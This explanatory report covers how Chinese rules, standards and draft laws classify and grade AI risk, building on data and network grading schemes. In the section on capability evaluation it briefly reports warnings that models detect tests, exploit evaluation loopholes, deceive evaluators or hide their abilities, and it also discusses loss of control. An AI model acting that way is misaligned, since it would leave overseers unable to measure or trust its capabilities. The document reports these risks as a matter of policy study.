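# How China classifies and grades AI risk in its rules, standards and draft laws

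## What "classified and graded" means and who writes China's AI rules

Chinese regulators call their approach to governing artificial intelligence "classified and graded" (分类分级) supervision. They sort AI systems, services or risks by type, rank them by the harm they could do, and intend to impose stricter duties on the higher ranks. The method comes from earlier data and network security law, including the Data Security Law of 2021. China has no national AI law, so the ranks are spread across rules, standards and guidance documents that different bodies wrote for different purposes, and draft laws that scholars published on their own initiative. A tier in any of these documents is a rank or category that carries, or is meant to carry, its own duties.

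### Sorting and ranking

Classification (分类) sorts things by kind and grading (分级) ranks them by degree, but English summaries often conflate the two. A nurse at a hospital emergency desk does both. She classifies patients by the kind of problem they have, such as a burn or a broken wrist, to decide which doctor they see. She grades them by urgency to decide how long they wait, so two patients with burns may wait very different times.

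The rule document that most clearly separates classification from grading is a draft national standard on AI applications, which TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released in July 2026. According to China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*, the draft classifies an application by the setting in which it runs, the task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. In a separate step, the assessor grades the application at one of five levels by combining the probability of harm with its severity.

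Other documents separate classification from grading differently. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, classifies risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its application, or its knock-on effects on society. It lists the application's setting, level of intelligence and scale as factors for grading. A system's capability therefore helps determine its category under the draft standard, but its grade under the Framework. Under the draft, a very capable system falls into a different category, and its grade rises only if someone also judges that harm is likely or would be severe.

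Grading also came later than classification. The first version of the Framework, from 2024, catalogued risks, and the 2025 version added principles for grading them, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes. A company can't work out from a catalogue alone how much it has to do about each risk. State media presented the 2026 version as a further step towards grading. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported more emphasis on classification and grading, and on measures that match the level of risk.

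### Four yardsticks for a tier

To rank anything, a regulator has to measure something, and for AI there are four main candidates.

One way to grade AI risk is by use, which the European Union's AI Act relies on heavily. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, lists spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games as examples of applications that face few rules or none. Use is a good measure of what is at stake where a system operates, since a wrong output does more damage in surgery than in spam filtering. But it does not capture what a general-purpose model can do outside the use its provider declared. For example, the model behind a customer service chatbot may also be good at writing malicious code.

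The direct alternative is to measure what the model can do, whoever deploys it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers who specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for the biological case, evaluators can have novices simulate the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed. Such tests reveal only the abilities that evaluators manage to elicit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. In China, TC260's Framework also lists models that deceive evaluators or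 hide their real abilities as a risk.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, can be measured without behavioural tests, and developers can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer evaluation, with safeguards then chosen based on the evaluation's findings. But this measure misses abilities that developers gain with little compute or by methods that aren't counted. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, the initial phase of training accounted for 90–99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later training for reasoning, on machine-made data and on distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, and regulators' formulas often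 leave these out. Compute has become a weaker proxy for ability, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) illustrates. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations, the figure at which a since-revoked US executive order had required developers to report.

The last candidate is reach, meaning how many people use a service or how strongly it could sway them. Chinese law has its own version. A service with "public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity" must undergo a security assessment and complete filing (备案), a form of registration with the regulator. Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the audience, such as false news, but a poor one for harms that need only a single user. A model that could help one group build a weapon might have a few hundred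 customers, and a model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff has no public users.

### Who issues what

A tier matters only as much as the document that contains it, whatever the tier measures. China's AI documents range from statutes that bind everyone to essays written in the form of statutes, which have no legal force, and they can look much alike in translation.

The National People's Congress (NPC) is the national legislature. It meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws between those meetings. The State Council, led by the premier, is the central government. The two bodies below that level that matter most for AI are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The CAC is the lead regulator of online content, data and public AI services, and also serves as the office of a Communist Party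 commission on cyberspace. MIIT oversees telecommunications and manufacturing, which gives it influence over AI. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) formally belongs to the national standards administration but works under the CAC's guidance.

| Instrument | Issuer | How far it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National law (法律) | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binds nationwide; only the constitution ranks higher |
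| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Binds nationwide, subject to national law |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC and MIIT, alone or jointly | Binds nationwide within the issuer's remit; needs a basis in a higher instrument to add duties |
| Local regulation (地方性法规) | People's congresses of provinces and larger cities, or their standing committees | Binds within the province or city |
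| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body that it authorises | Binds; nobody may sell or supply products or services that fail it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards administration | Voluntary, with exceptions in practice |
| Technical guidance | TC260 and similar bodies | No legal force |
| Scholars' draft law | Academics | No legal force |

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the ranking of the first four rows. Departmental rules matter most for AI, because China's main binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI are all of this kind. Under Article 91, a department may not use such a rule to add to the obligations of citizens or companies, or to enlarge its own powers, without grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The CAC therefore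 has to base each duty in any demanding regime for powerful models on a higher-ranking instrument, such as the Data Security Law.

When a subject falls under several departments, they must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI list seven issuing bodies, including MIIT. The list of possible issuers has also grown. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that the original law gave rule-making power to two categories of State Council agencies; the amended text adds "bodies prescribed by law".

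Local regulations can do more than their place in the table suggests. On many subjects where the state has no law or regulation yet, a province may legislate first, and its provisions lapse only where they contradict a later national law or regulation. Shanghai's people's congress did this in 2022 when it passed a regulation on promoting the AI industry. A departmental rule also doesn't automatically override a local regulation. If the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council may decide on its own to apply the local regulation, but it must refer the matter to the NPC Standing Committee if it prefers the departmental rule.

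A separate statute governs standards, the *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), which SESEC, a European standards project, has translated into English. Companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state "encourages" the adoption of recommended ones. The law reserves mandatory standards for purposes such as protecting health, safety of life and property, national security and basic social management. AI has at least one mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content. Most other AI standards are recommended ones, drafted by technical committees such as TC260.

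Recommended standards are not entirely optional. The Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and a company that declares a recommended (GB/T) standard must then meet it or face civil liability if its products or services fall short. China Briefing says regulators often use recommended standards as the benchmark for judging whether a company has complied with a binding law, and expects state-owned enterprises to write the 2026 grading standard into their tenders before any law requires it. This is the reading of a consultancy that sells compliance advice, but it is plausible that regulators would use standards this way, because a law that demands "necessary measures" doesn't specify what an inspector should check.

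Guidance is one step further removed from law. When TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework on 14 September 2026, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) credited the CAC with guiding the work and named one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the document is not mandatory law, but that supervisors can use it as a ruler to measure a company.

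The framework also previews later standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and that ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classifying and grading risk. A draft on that subject followed in July 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence while holding back from new binding law. The CAC has nonetheless added rules on AI that imitates human companions.

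Scholars' drafts of an AI law need the most careful reading, because they have chapters, numbered articles and penalties, and foreign readers have sometimes mistaken them for government bills. Under the Legislation Law, bills can be submitted by state organs such as the State Council and the Supreme People's Court, by the legislature's own committees and delegations, and by groups of legislators (thirty deputies for the full NPC, ten members for the Standing Committee), but not by academics. Legislators may invite experts to comment on a bill, and a good draft may supply wording for one, but a scholars' draft is only a publication until an authorised sponsor takes it up.

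### Dangerous capability

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The definition deliberately contains no number, and the models it covers change as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, also defines the frontier by capability, without fixed thresholds for size or compute. Its term "frontier AI" is broader, though, and includes specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on top of models.

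Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large-scale harm, for instance if people use AI to make mass-casualty weapons or lose control of it. Qiao and colleagues add that such harm is hard to reverse, and acknowledge that the conditions that could trigger it are poorly understood. The opening principles of TC260's Framework, an official Chinese guidance document, call for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

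"Loss of control" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition because it excludes lesser accidents. The Chinese word 失控 also covers lesser accidents. The Framework uses it for an AI agent that misbehaves and for a single robot that goes wrong in a warehouse fleet, and it also discusses AI that escapes human control altogether. In a Chinese text, 失控 may therefore refer to a minor malfunction or a complete loss of human control, and only the context shows which.

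An AI system can be placed in a high tier for reasons other than dangerous capabilities. A modest chatbot with fifty million users may rank high because of its reach, and a modest model that helps run a power grid may rank high because of its use. The main questions about each Chinese instrument are therefore whether a high tier ever means "a dangerously capable model" and, if so, whether the document that sets the tier is binding.

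## Where the approach comes from: graded protection of data and networks

China's method for grading AI risk comes from two older systems that grade networks and data by potential harm. The Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which long predates AI regulation, sorts networks and information systems into five levels, and most operators have to file the result with the police. The Data Security Law of 2021 sorts data into grades and leaves most of the grading to ministries and regions. Under both, someone has to judge who would be harmed if the system failed or the data leaked, and how badly.

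### Networks on five levels

The scheme's grading guide is GB/T 22240-2020, a recommended national standard that replaced the 2008 edition. The drafters revised it to fit the Cybersecurity Law and newer technology such as cloud computing and industrial control systems, according to the introduction in Code of China's *Information security technology-Classification guide for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2020). Operators use it to grade information systems, network infrastructure and collections of data, as long as these contain no state secrets.

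The operator first decides whose interests would suffer if the system were out of action or breached, then picks one of three degrees of harm. Each combination has a level. The broadcasting regulator reproduced the matrix in a guide for its own sector, National Radio and Television Administration's *广播电视网络安全等级保护定级指南* (2020):

| Whose interests suffer | General harm | Serious harm | Particularly serious harm |
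| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and public interests | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The grade depends more on who or what is harmed (the row) than on how severe the harm is (the column). A system that could do even slight harm to national security is graded level 3, while one that could do very serious harm to its users without disturbing public order is graded level 2 at most.

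Grading the degree of harm takes judgement. In the broadcasting guide, general harm leaves an organisation's main functions running, serious harm markedly reduces its capacity, and particularly serious harm can leave it unable to function. To make grading easier, the regulator lists typical systems with a minimum level for each. The minimum is level 4 for the system that puts a national broadcaster's programmes on air, level 3 for the equivalent system at a county station, and level 2 for the county station's production system.

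At level 1, the operator may settle the grade alone. From level 2 upwards, the operator must have experts review the grade, report it to the ministry in charge and file it with the police, who can reject it and make the operator start again. A companion standard, GB/T 22239-2019, sets the protective measures for levels 1 to 4. At level 3, the usual level for government, finance, healthcare and energy systems, the measures cover ten areas from the physical site to daily operations, and licensed testing organisations reassess the system periodically, according to Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)*. Level 4 has heavier requirements. For level 5, a note in the English edition from Standards of China (2019) refers to a special management regime but does not describe it.

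Both are recommended standards, but Article 27 of the Data Security Law requires anyone who handles data over the internet to meet their data security duties on the basis of the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. Article 45 lets regulators fine those who don't.

In the matrix, size counts towards the degree of harm. According to another translation of the grading guide, *Information security technology* (2020), operators can measure a loss of service by the area it covers, the number of users or the volume of business. The securities industry's version of the matrix, Beijing Municipal Government's *网络和信息系统分类表*, sets numerical thresholds. A securities firm's real-time trading system is in class 4 if it averaged more than a million active users a day over the past 20 trading days, class 3 if it averaged more than 100,000, and class 2 if it averaged more than 1,000. An exchange's central auction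 system is in class 5 whatever its user numbers.

### Data in three grades

Article 21 of the Data Security Law ranks data partly by their importance to economic and social development (DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The other criterion is how much altering, destroying, leaking, or illegally obtaining or using the data would endanger national security, public interests, or the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The law names only the two upper grades, important data and core data. Core data relate to national security, the lifelines of the national economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests.

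| Data | Main duties under the law | Fines for organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All data | Security management system, staff training, technical safeguards | 50,000–500,000 yuan; up to 2 million for refusing to correct a breach or causing serious consequences |
| Important data | The same, plus a named person and body in charge, periodic risk assessments reported to the regulator, and export controls | The same; at least 100,000 yuan possible for unlawful export |
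| Core data | A "stricter management system", without details | 2–10 million yuan if a breach endangers sovereignty, security or development interests |

The law relies on catalogues, rather than a definition, to identify important data. A national coordination mechanism leads ministries in drawing up the catalogues, and each region and department then determines a specific catalogue for its own territory or sector.

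In March 2024, another recommended standard, GB/T 43697-2024, set out the method for filling the catalogues. It took effect that October. An English version, Code of China's *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024), defines important data, which it calls "key data", as data in specific fields, groups or regions, or above a certain precision and scale, whose leak, alteration or destruction may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. Data that affect only one organisation or individual citizens generally don't qualify.

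Companies begin with an inventory of their data. They then classify each item by industry and afterwards by business attributes, such as the process that produced it or the people it describes. Huld, in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*, sets out the grading that follows. The company notes features that affect the stakes, including the data's precision, scale, coverage and region. It then works through six possible victims of a leak or misuse, estimates the harm to each, and looks up the grade. The lookup table appears in a Japanese translation from a centre that advises exporters, CISTEC's *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024):

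| What suffers | General harm | Serious harm | Particularly serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National security | Important | Core | Core |
| Economic operation, social order or public interests | General | Important | Core |
| Rights of organisations or individuals | General | General | General |

If harm to different victims would give the data different grades, the data gets the highest one. Companies must also consider what several datasets would reveal if combined. Economic and social importance, the law's first criterion, is now only one of the features used to estimate harm.

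Annex G of the standard also lists factors that point to important data. Linklaters' *China*, a law firm's briefing, counts 17 categories of them, including unpublished territorial data, nuclear plant designs, undisclosed software vulnerabilities and data that may affect the security of AI.

### Grading one dataset

An agricultural technology company might hold an unpublished database of every grain plot in a province, listing each plot's boundary coordinates, soil quality, yield forecast and farmer's name. The sector guide for such data, the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs' *农业农村数据分类分级指南* (2026), applies the national method to farming and is still a consultation draft.

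The company first classifies the database. The draft's 23 top-level categories follow the ministry's division of work, and this database falls under farmland construction, then cultivated-land quality, then quality monitoring.

To grade the database, the company considers each interest that a leak could harm. A leak would expose farmers' names and landholdings, but harm to individuals alone leaves the data in the general grade. Leaked forecasts could also move grain prices. The draft counts a direct effect on the trend of farm prices as serious harm to the economy, which makes the database important data. The draft also lists food security as a national security interest. A "threat" to it is general harm, which also makes the database important data, while a "serious threat" makes it core data.

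The database is therefore at least important data. Annex G supports this because it lists unpublished data on the area and changing quality of cultivated land. Whether the database is core data depends on the word "serious", which the draft does not quantify. The draft also grades data with "high coverage", such as data that span one or more provinces, as core, but only if they directly affect political security. A single farm's rows from the same database would almost certainly be general data.

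If the data keep the grade "important", the company must put someone in charge of them, assess the risks periodically and pass a CAC security assessment before sending them abroad. But the company's own grade isn't final. It submits its results to the authorities, and under CAC rules that Huld describes, data count as important for export only if a regulator has explicitly identified them as such. A company could therefore apply the method correctly, grade its data as important, and find that no catalogue mentions them.

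### Catalogues that came late

This happened often, because the catalogues were slow to appear. The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. Work on a separate national standard for identifying important data had started in April 2021, and CISTEC traces three drafts between January and May 2022, after which the project ended without a standard. Annex G covered the subject two years later. By then the drafters had removed some categories from a version leaked in 2023, including data affecting political security and ideology. Linklaters guessed that these had been reclassified as core data or state secrets, under rules not yet public.

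South China Morning Post's *China’s data regulations need more ‘clarity’, EU companies say in survey* reports that 81% of companies in a European Union Chamber of Commerce in China survey wanted a clearer explanation of "important data", compared with 59% for "personal information". According to SESEC, the chamber later asked for draft rules on energy data to be clarified with published catalogues, and with examples or numerical thresholds for phrases such as "a large scale" and "a high level of coverage".

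The CAC's export rule was the quickest remedy because companies no longer had to guess. It also moved the risk to the state, because sensitive data that nobody has listed can leave the country under lighter procedures. Regulators have since worked through the backlog. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024 and 2025 MIIT issued identification guidelines for industry and telecommunications and required companies to submit their categories of important data, while free-trade zones, including those in Tianjin and Chongqing, published their own lists. Under Shanghai Municipal Government's trial rules on data exports, *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, city departments organise companies in their sectors to grade their own data. The departments then use the results to compile the catalogue of important data, which they file with the national coordination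 office.

Finance has moved furthest towards numerical criteria. In June 2026 six agencies, including the CAC and the central bank, published a guide for financial information services. Duan, Quan and colleagues (2026) write in *从原则到细则* that it gives fairly clear quantitative criteria for when a large body of personal information may become important data. The guide also splits general data into sensitive and ordinary grades. Linklaters had noted this split in the January draft, and the final version kept the draft's grading method. Separate rules cover banks and insurers, central-bank business, and securities firms, so a financial group may have to grade its data under several schemes.

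Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that China still has no unified catalogue detailed enough for organisations to be certain whether their data count as important. They call the existing catalogues "spotty". Some are in free-trade-zone lists, others are in sector rules or technical standards, and regulators sometimes designate data case by case. Yet an exporter needs to know that its data are important before it can apply for approval. Frank Chen of the South China Morning Post reports that a 2026 white paper from the American companies' chamber of commerce credited China with "incremental" advances on cross-border data.

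### What carries over to AI

The law firm Bird & Bird describes China's AI governance as a "related, but separate extension" of its data governance. How much of the grading method can be applied to AI depends on the assumptions in the older standards about what is being graded.

The harm matrix can be applied to AI as well as to data. An assessor can ask who would suffer, and how badly, about a hospital's diagnostic model as easily as about its patient database. The top of the scale also covers very large harms. The agriculture draft's examples of particularly serious harm include a long breakdown of public services across most of a province, affecting, for example, more than ten million people.

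The matrix needs two changes to work for AI, though. In the network guide, harm starts when something damages the system, such as an attack or a breakdown. But a model can do harm while working as its developer built it, because a user misuses it or because it takes an action nobody intended. The data standard comes closer to covering this, since it counts illegal use as well as leaks and tampering. Neither matrix includes likelihood, which matters when one system makes a dangerous error every day and another makes one once a decade. The 2026 draft standard for AI applications adds likelihood.

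Sector catalogues carry over to uses of AI. A health regulator that can list sensitive medical data can also list medical uses of AI that need extra care, and the securities industry could grade a trading assistant by its number of users, as it does a trading system. But a general-purpose model belongs to no single ministry's sector, so catalogues alone would grade only its uses, not the model itself. Catalogues may also arrive too late. Agriculture had only a draft data guide almost five years after the law took effect, and developers replace their models far more often than that. A default like the one in the CAC's export rule, which treats anything unlisted as ordinary, would be a poor fit for models in particular, because regulators can't list an ability that nobody has seen yet.

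Self-grading would probably remain too, if only because no regulator can inspect every system. Companies that grade themselves have a reason to grade low, and the network scheme counters this by having outside experts, the ministry and the police review grades from level 2 upwards. Those reviewers can learn most of what they need about a payroll system from its documentation, but for an AI model they would need tests of what it can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that such tests can miss dangerous abilities.

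Deciding what object to grade is harder. Under the National Radio and Television Administration's guide, an information system must have a definite party responsible for its security and carry a relatively independent business application. A broadcaster's playout system easily meets both conditions, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of applications, many run by companies its developer has never dealt with.

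Cloud computing raised a milder version of this problem, and the solution is the nearest precedent for AI. Regulators have public cloud operators grade the platform separately from each customer's system, and the platform should in principle rank no lower than the systems it carries. If AI were graded the same way, developers and deployers would each get a grade, and a model would rank at least as high as its most sensitive use. This could work where customers reach the model through the developer's servers, because the developer can find out who they are and restrict what they do. But it would also push nearly every popular model towards the top grade, since some customer is bound to use it in a ministry or a power company, and a grade that includes almost everything is of little use for setting priorities. The developer of a model whose weights anyone can download also has no list of uses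 on which to base a grade.

The method also fits AI updates poorly. Operators must regrade a network system when the information it processes or the range of its services changes enough to alter the potential harm. If a developer replaced a chatbot's model with a much more capable one but kept the same service, users and declared purpose, this rule would not clearly require a new grade. A rule for AI would also have to cover changes in capability, including those that come from new tools.

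Data can be copied as easily as AI models, and the data rules deal with this by placing duties on whoever handles important data. A similar rule could apply to each new deployer of a model. But a new deployer may retrain the model or remove its safeguards, so that the old grade no longer describes it. GB/T 43697 covers a partly similar case, derived data, meaning data produced by processing other data, and includes an annex on how to grade them. A retrained model could likewise need its own grade, though someone would first have to know that it exists.

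The data grades also apply directly to the data that developers use to train AI. Under Annex G, data that could be used to make biological weapons or attack important computer systems may count as important data, and a developer who trains on it would take on the duties for that grade. It is much less clear that the grade also applies to the finished model. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include a file of model weights, but Annex G doesn't mention weights. A developer may also build a dangerously capable model entirely from public data that no one would grade above general.

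## How rules in force sort AI services

China's binding rules sort AI services mainly by what they do. Separate departmental rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and AI companions, each with its own duties. Most of these rules make only one further distinction, requiring services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the CAC. Regulators have promised finer grades since 2022, but none of the rules contains a scale like the five levels for networks or the three grades for data.

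### The public-opinion test

The test is older than the AI rules. In 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued provisions on security assessments for online services with public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity. Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and mini-programs, among others. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity.

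Under Article 3, providers have to assess their own services at launch. They must do so again if new technology or a marked rise in users substantially changes a service's capacity to influence people, or if the spread of illegal or harmful content shows that the safeguards are too weak. Officials can also order an assessment. The provisions don't put a number on a "marked" rise. They also don't require a large audience, so a forum with hardly any members is covered from the day it opens, because people could organise through it.

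Chatbots are an awkward fit. Each user talks to a chatbot separately and never meets the others, so nobody can rally a crowd there, but a single model may answer the same political question for millions of people. The later AI rules reuse the phrase without redefining it for AI, which leaves the CAC free to apply it broadly, and it seems to do so. In July 2026, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice from the Beijing cyberspace office's account, 网信北京, announced filings for seven generative AI services that run on phones. One was Apple Intelligence, a set of assistant features that has little in common with a forum.

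### Recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

The provisions on algorithm recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, cover five types of algorithm: those that generate content, those that personalise it, those that rank it, those that search or filter it, and those that dispatch work or make decisions, such as assigning orders to delivery riders. Some duties apply to providers of any size. For example, all providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not design algorithms that encourage addiction.

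Article 23 contains the first promise of grading. It directs the CAC and other departments to set up a classified and graded management system for providers, based on:

- public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity
- the type of content
- the number of users
- the importance of the data that the algorithm processes
- how far the algorithm influences users' behaviour

These criteria would let regulators separate a news feed with 300 million readers from a small shop's product rankings. They cover reach, the sensitivity of the data and the effect on users, but not how capable the algorithm is. However, Article 23 sets no levels, and it does not weight the criteria or attach duties to them.

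The articles that follow use only the first criterion. Under Article 24, a provider with public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, the field of application and the results of a self-assessment. Because a provider may file after launch, the filing requirement is closer to registration than licensing. Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment.

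The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (English version by China Law Translate) have applied since 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. The provisions repeat the filing duty for services with public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity, and extend it to companies that supply such services with technology.

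The deep synthesis provisions also require security assessments for some tools regardless of audience size. Under Article 15, suppliers must assess tools that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, and tools that generate objects or scenes which could affect national security or the national image. A face-swapping tool with a hundred users therefore needs an assessment. This is a narrow example of classification by capability, in this case the capability to impersonate people. Article 17 similarly requires conspicuous labels on content that could mislead the public, such as cloned voices, swapped faces and text that imitates a real person's conversation.

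### Generative AI: filing and registration

Two articles of the interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, call for grading. Article 3 commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" as well as classified and graded supervision. Article 16 requires the relevant departments to draw up classified and graded rules or guidelines suited to the technology and to its uses in different industries. China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* provides an English text.

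Under Article 17, the obligations again depend on whether a service has public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity. A service that does must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 provisions. The CAC's consultation draft of April 2023 required both steps of every generative AI service for the public. The final text exempts public services without that capacity, but the exemption matters little if the CAC finds the capacity in nearly all of them.

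In an August 2023 analysis, Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, lawyers at Han Kun, described assessment and filing as the core regulatory requirements. They also reported that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app-store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The operator told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China. App stores can thus enforce the rules faster than government inspectors, and at little cost to the state.

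To file, providers test their own models against criteria that TC260 published as technical guidance in 2024. The criteria became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, a year later. The 2024 guidance lists 31 risks, including discrimination, infringements of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model has to answer at least 90% acceptably. The pass mark is the same for a small specialist chatbot and a national one. The guidance asks for protections that match the risk in important settings such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance, but doesn't divide those settings into levels.

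In practice, how an AI service is processed depends on whose model it uses, rather than on how much harm it could do. A company that offers its own model submits a filing through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing nationally. If an app calls a model that someone else has already filed, for example through an API (an interface that lets one program use another), the local office registers the app. A health-advice app built on a filed model would therefore register locally, while a poetry generator with its own model would need a national filing.

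By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, as MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by two thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled.

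Registration is also speeding up. Local offices registered 68 applications in May and June, according to 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 224 in September and October. There were only 133 new filings in the later period, so most newcomers to the CAC's lists now build on someone else's model. The totals don't measure the size or ability of the services, because a customer-service bot and one of the country's best models each count as one filing.

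The filing process is becoming more uniform. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and closed the older systems for algorithms and blockchain. The CAC also requires apps to show users the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page.

### AI companions and user numbers

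The newest category covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide sustained emotional interaction. Five agencies led by the CAC issued interim measures for these services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists the other four agencies as MIIT, the public security ministry, the planning commission and the market regulator. The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research tools unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The consultation draft had covered emotional interaction of any duration, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI.

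These measures contain a numerical trigger. Han Kun (2026) lists the circumstances in which a provider must assess the service and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office:

- it launches a companion service or adds companion functions to another service
- new technology or a new application causes a major change in the service
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
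- the service may create risks to national security or public interests
- the CAC or another department specifies further circumstances

*Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) places these triggers in Article 22 and gives the same figures. The figures also match the December 2025 draft, so the thresholds did not change during the consultation.

A companion app must be assessed at launch, however few users it has, so small services are not exempt. A service that grows past the user threshold must assess its risks again, but it does not move into a tier with heavier duties. The trigger for new technology may matter more for AI. Unlike the regrading rule for networks, it could clearly cover a switch to a much more capable model if the switch caused a major change in the service.

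Other Chinese rules use user numbers or similar counts. Since June 2025, organisations that store facial-recognition data on at least 100,000 people have had to file with the cyberspace authorities. The State Council's regulation on network data security, in force since January 2025, places extra duties on large platforms, defined as those with at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users, a complex business, and data processing that matters to national security, the economy or people's livelihoods. By contrast, the interim measures on generative AI contain no user threshold.

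Any grading in the companion measures is by user and situation. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and must get a guardian's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must offer comfort and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life or health is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Roeingh also describes a compulsory reminder after two hours of continuous use, regardless of the user's risk.

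The assessment covers eight areas, including training data, the make-up of the user base and protection for minors and the elderly. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. Those are small sums for a large technology company. Regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must run their own checks.

The largest companies responded by leaving the companion category. When the measures took effect, Alibaba's Qianwen closed its companion service, and ByteDance's Doubao gave people three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, a sister app. Tencent's Yuanbao had already closed its companion service on 30 June. A companion service must reassess itself at 100,000 users, but Doubao, with about 345 million monthly active users, remains a general assistant. Whether a service counts as an assistant or a companion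 therefore affects its provider's duties far more than gaining another hundred million users would.

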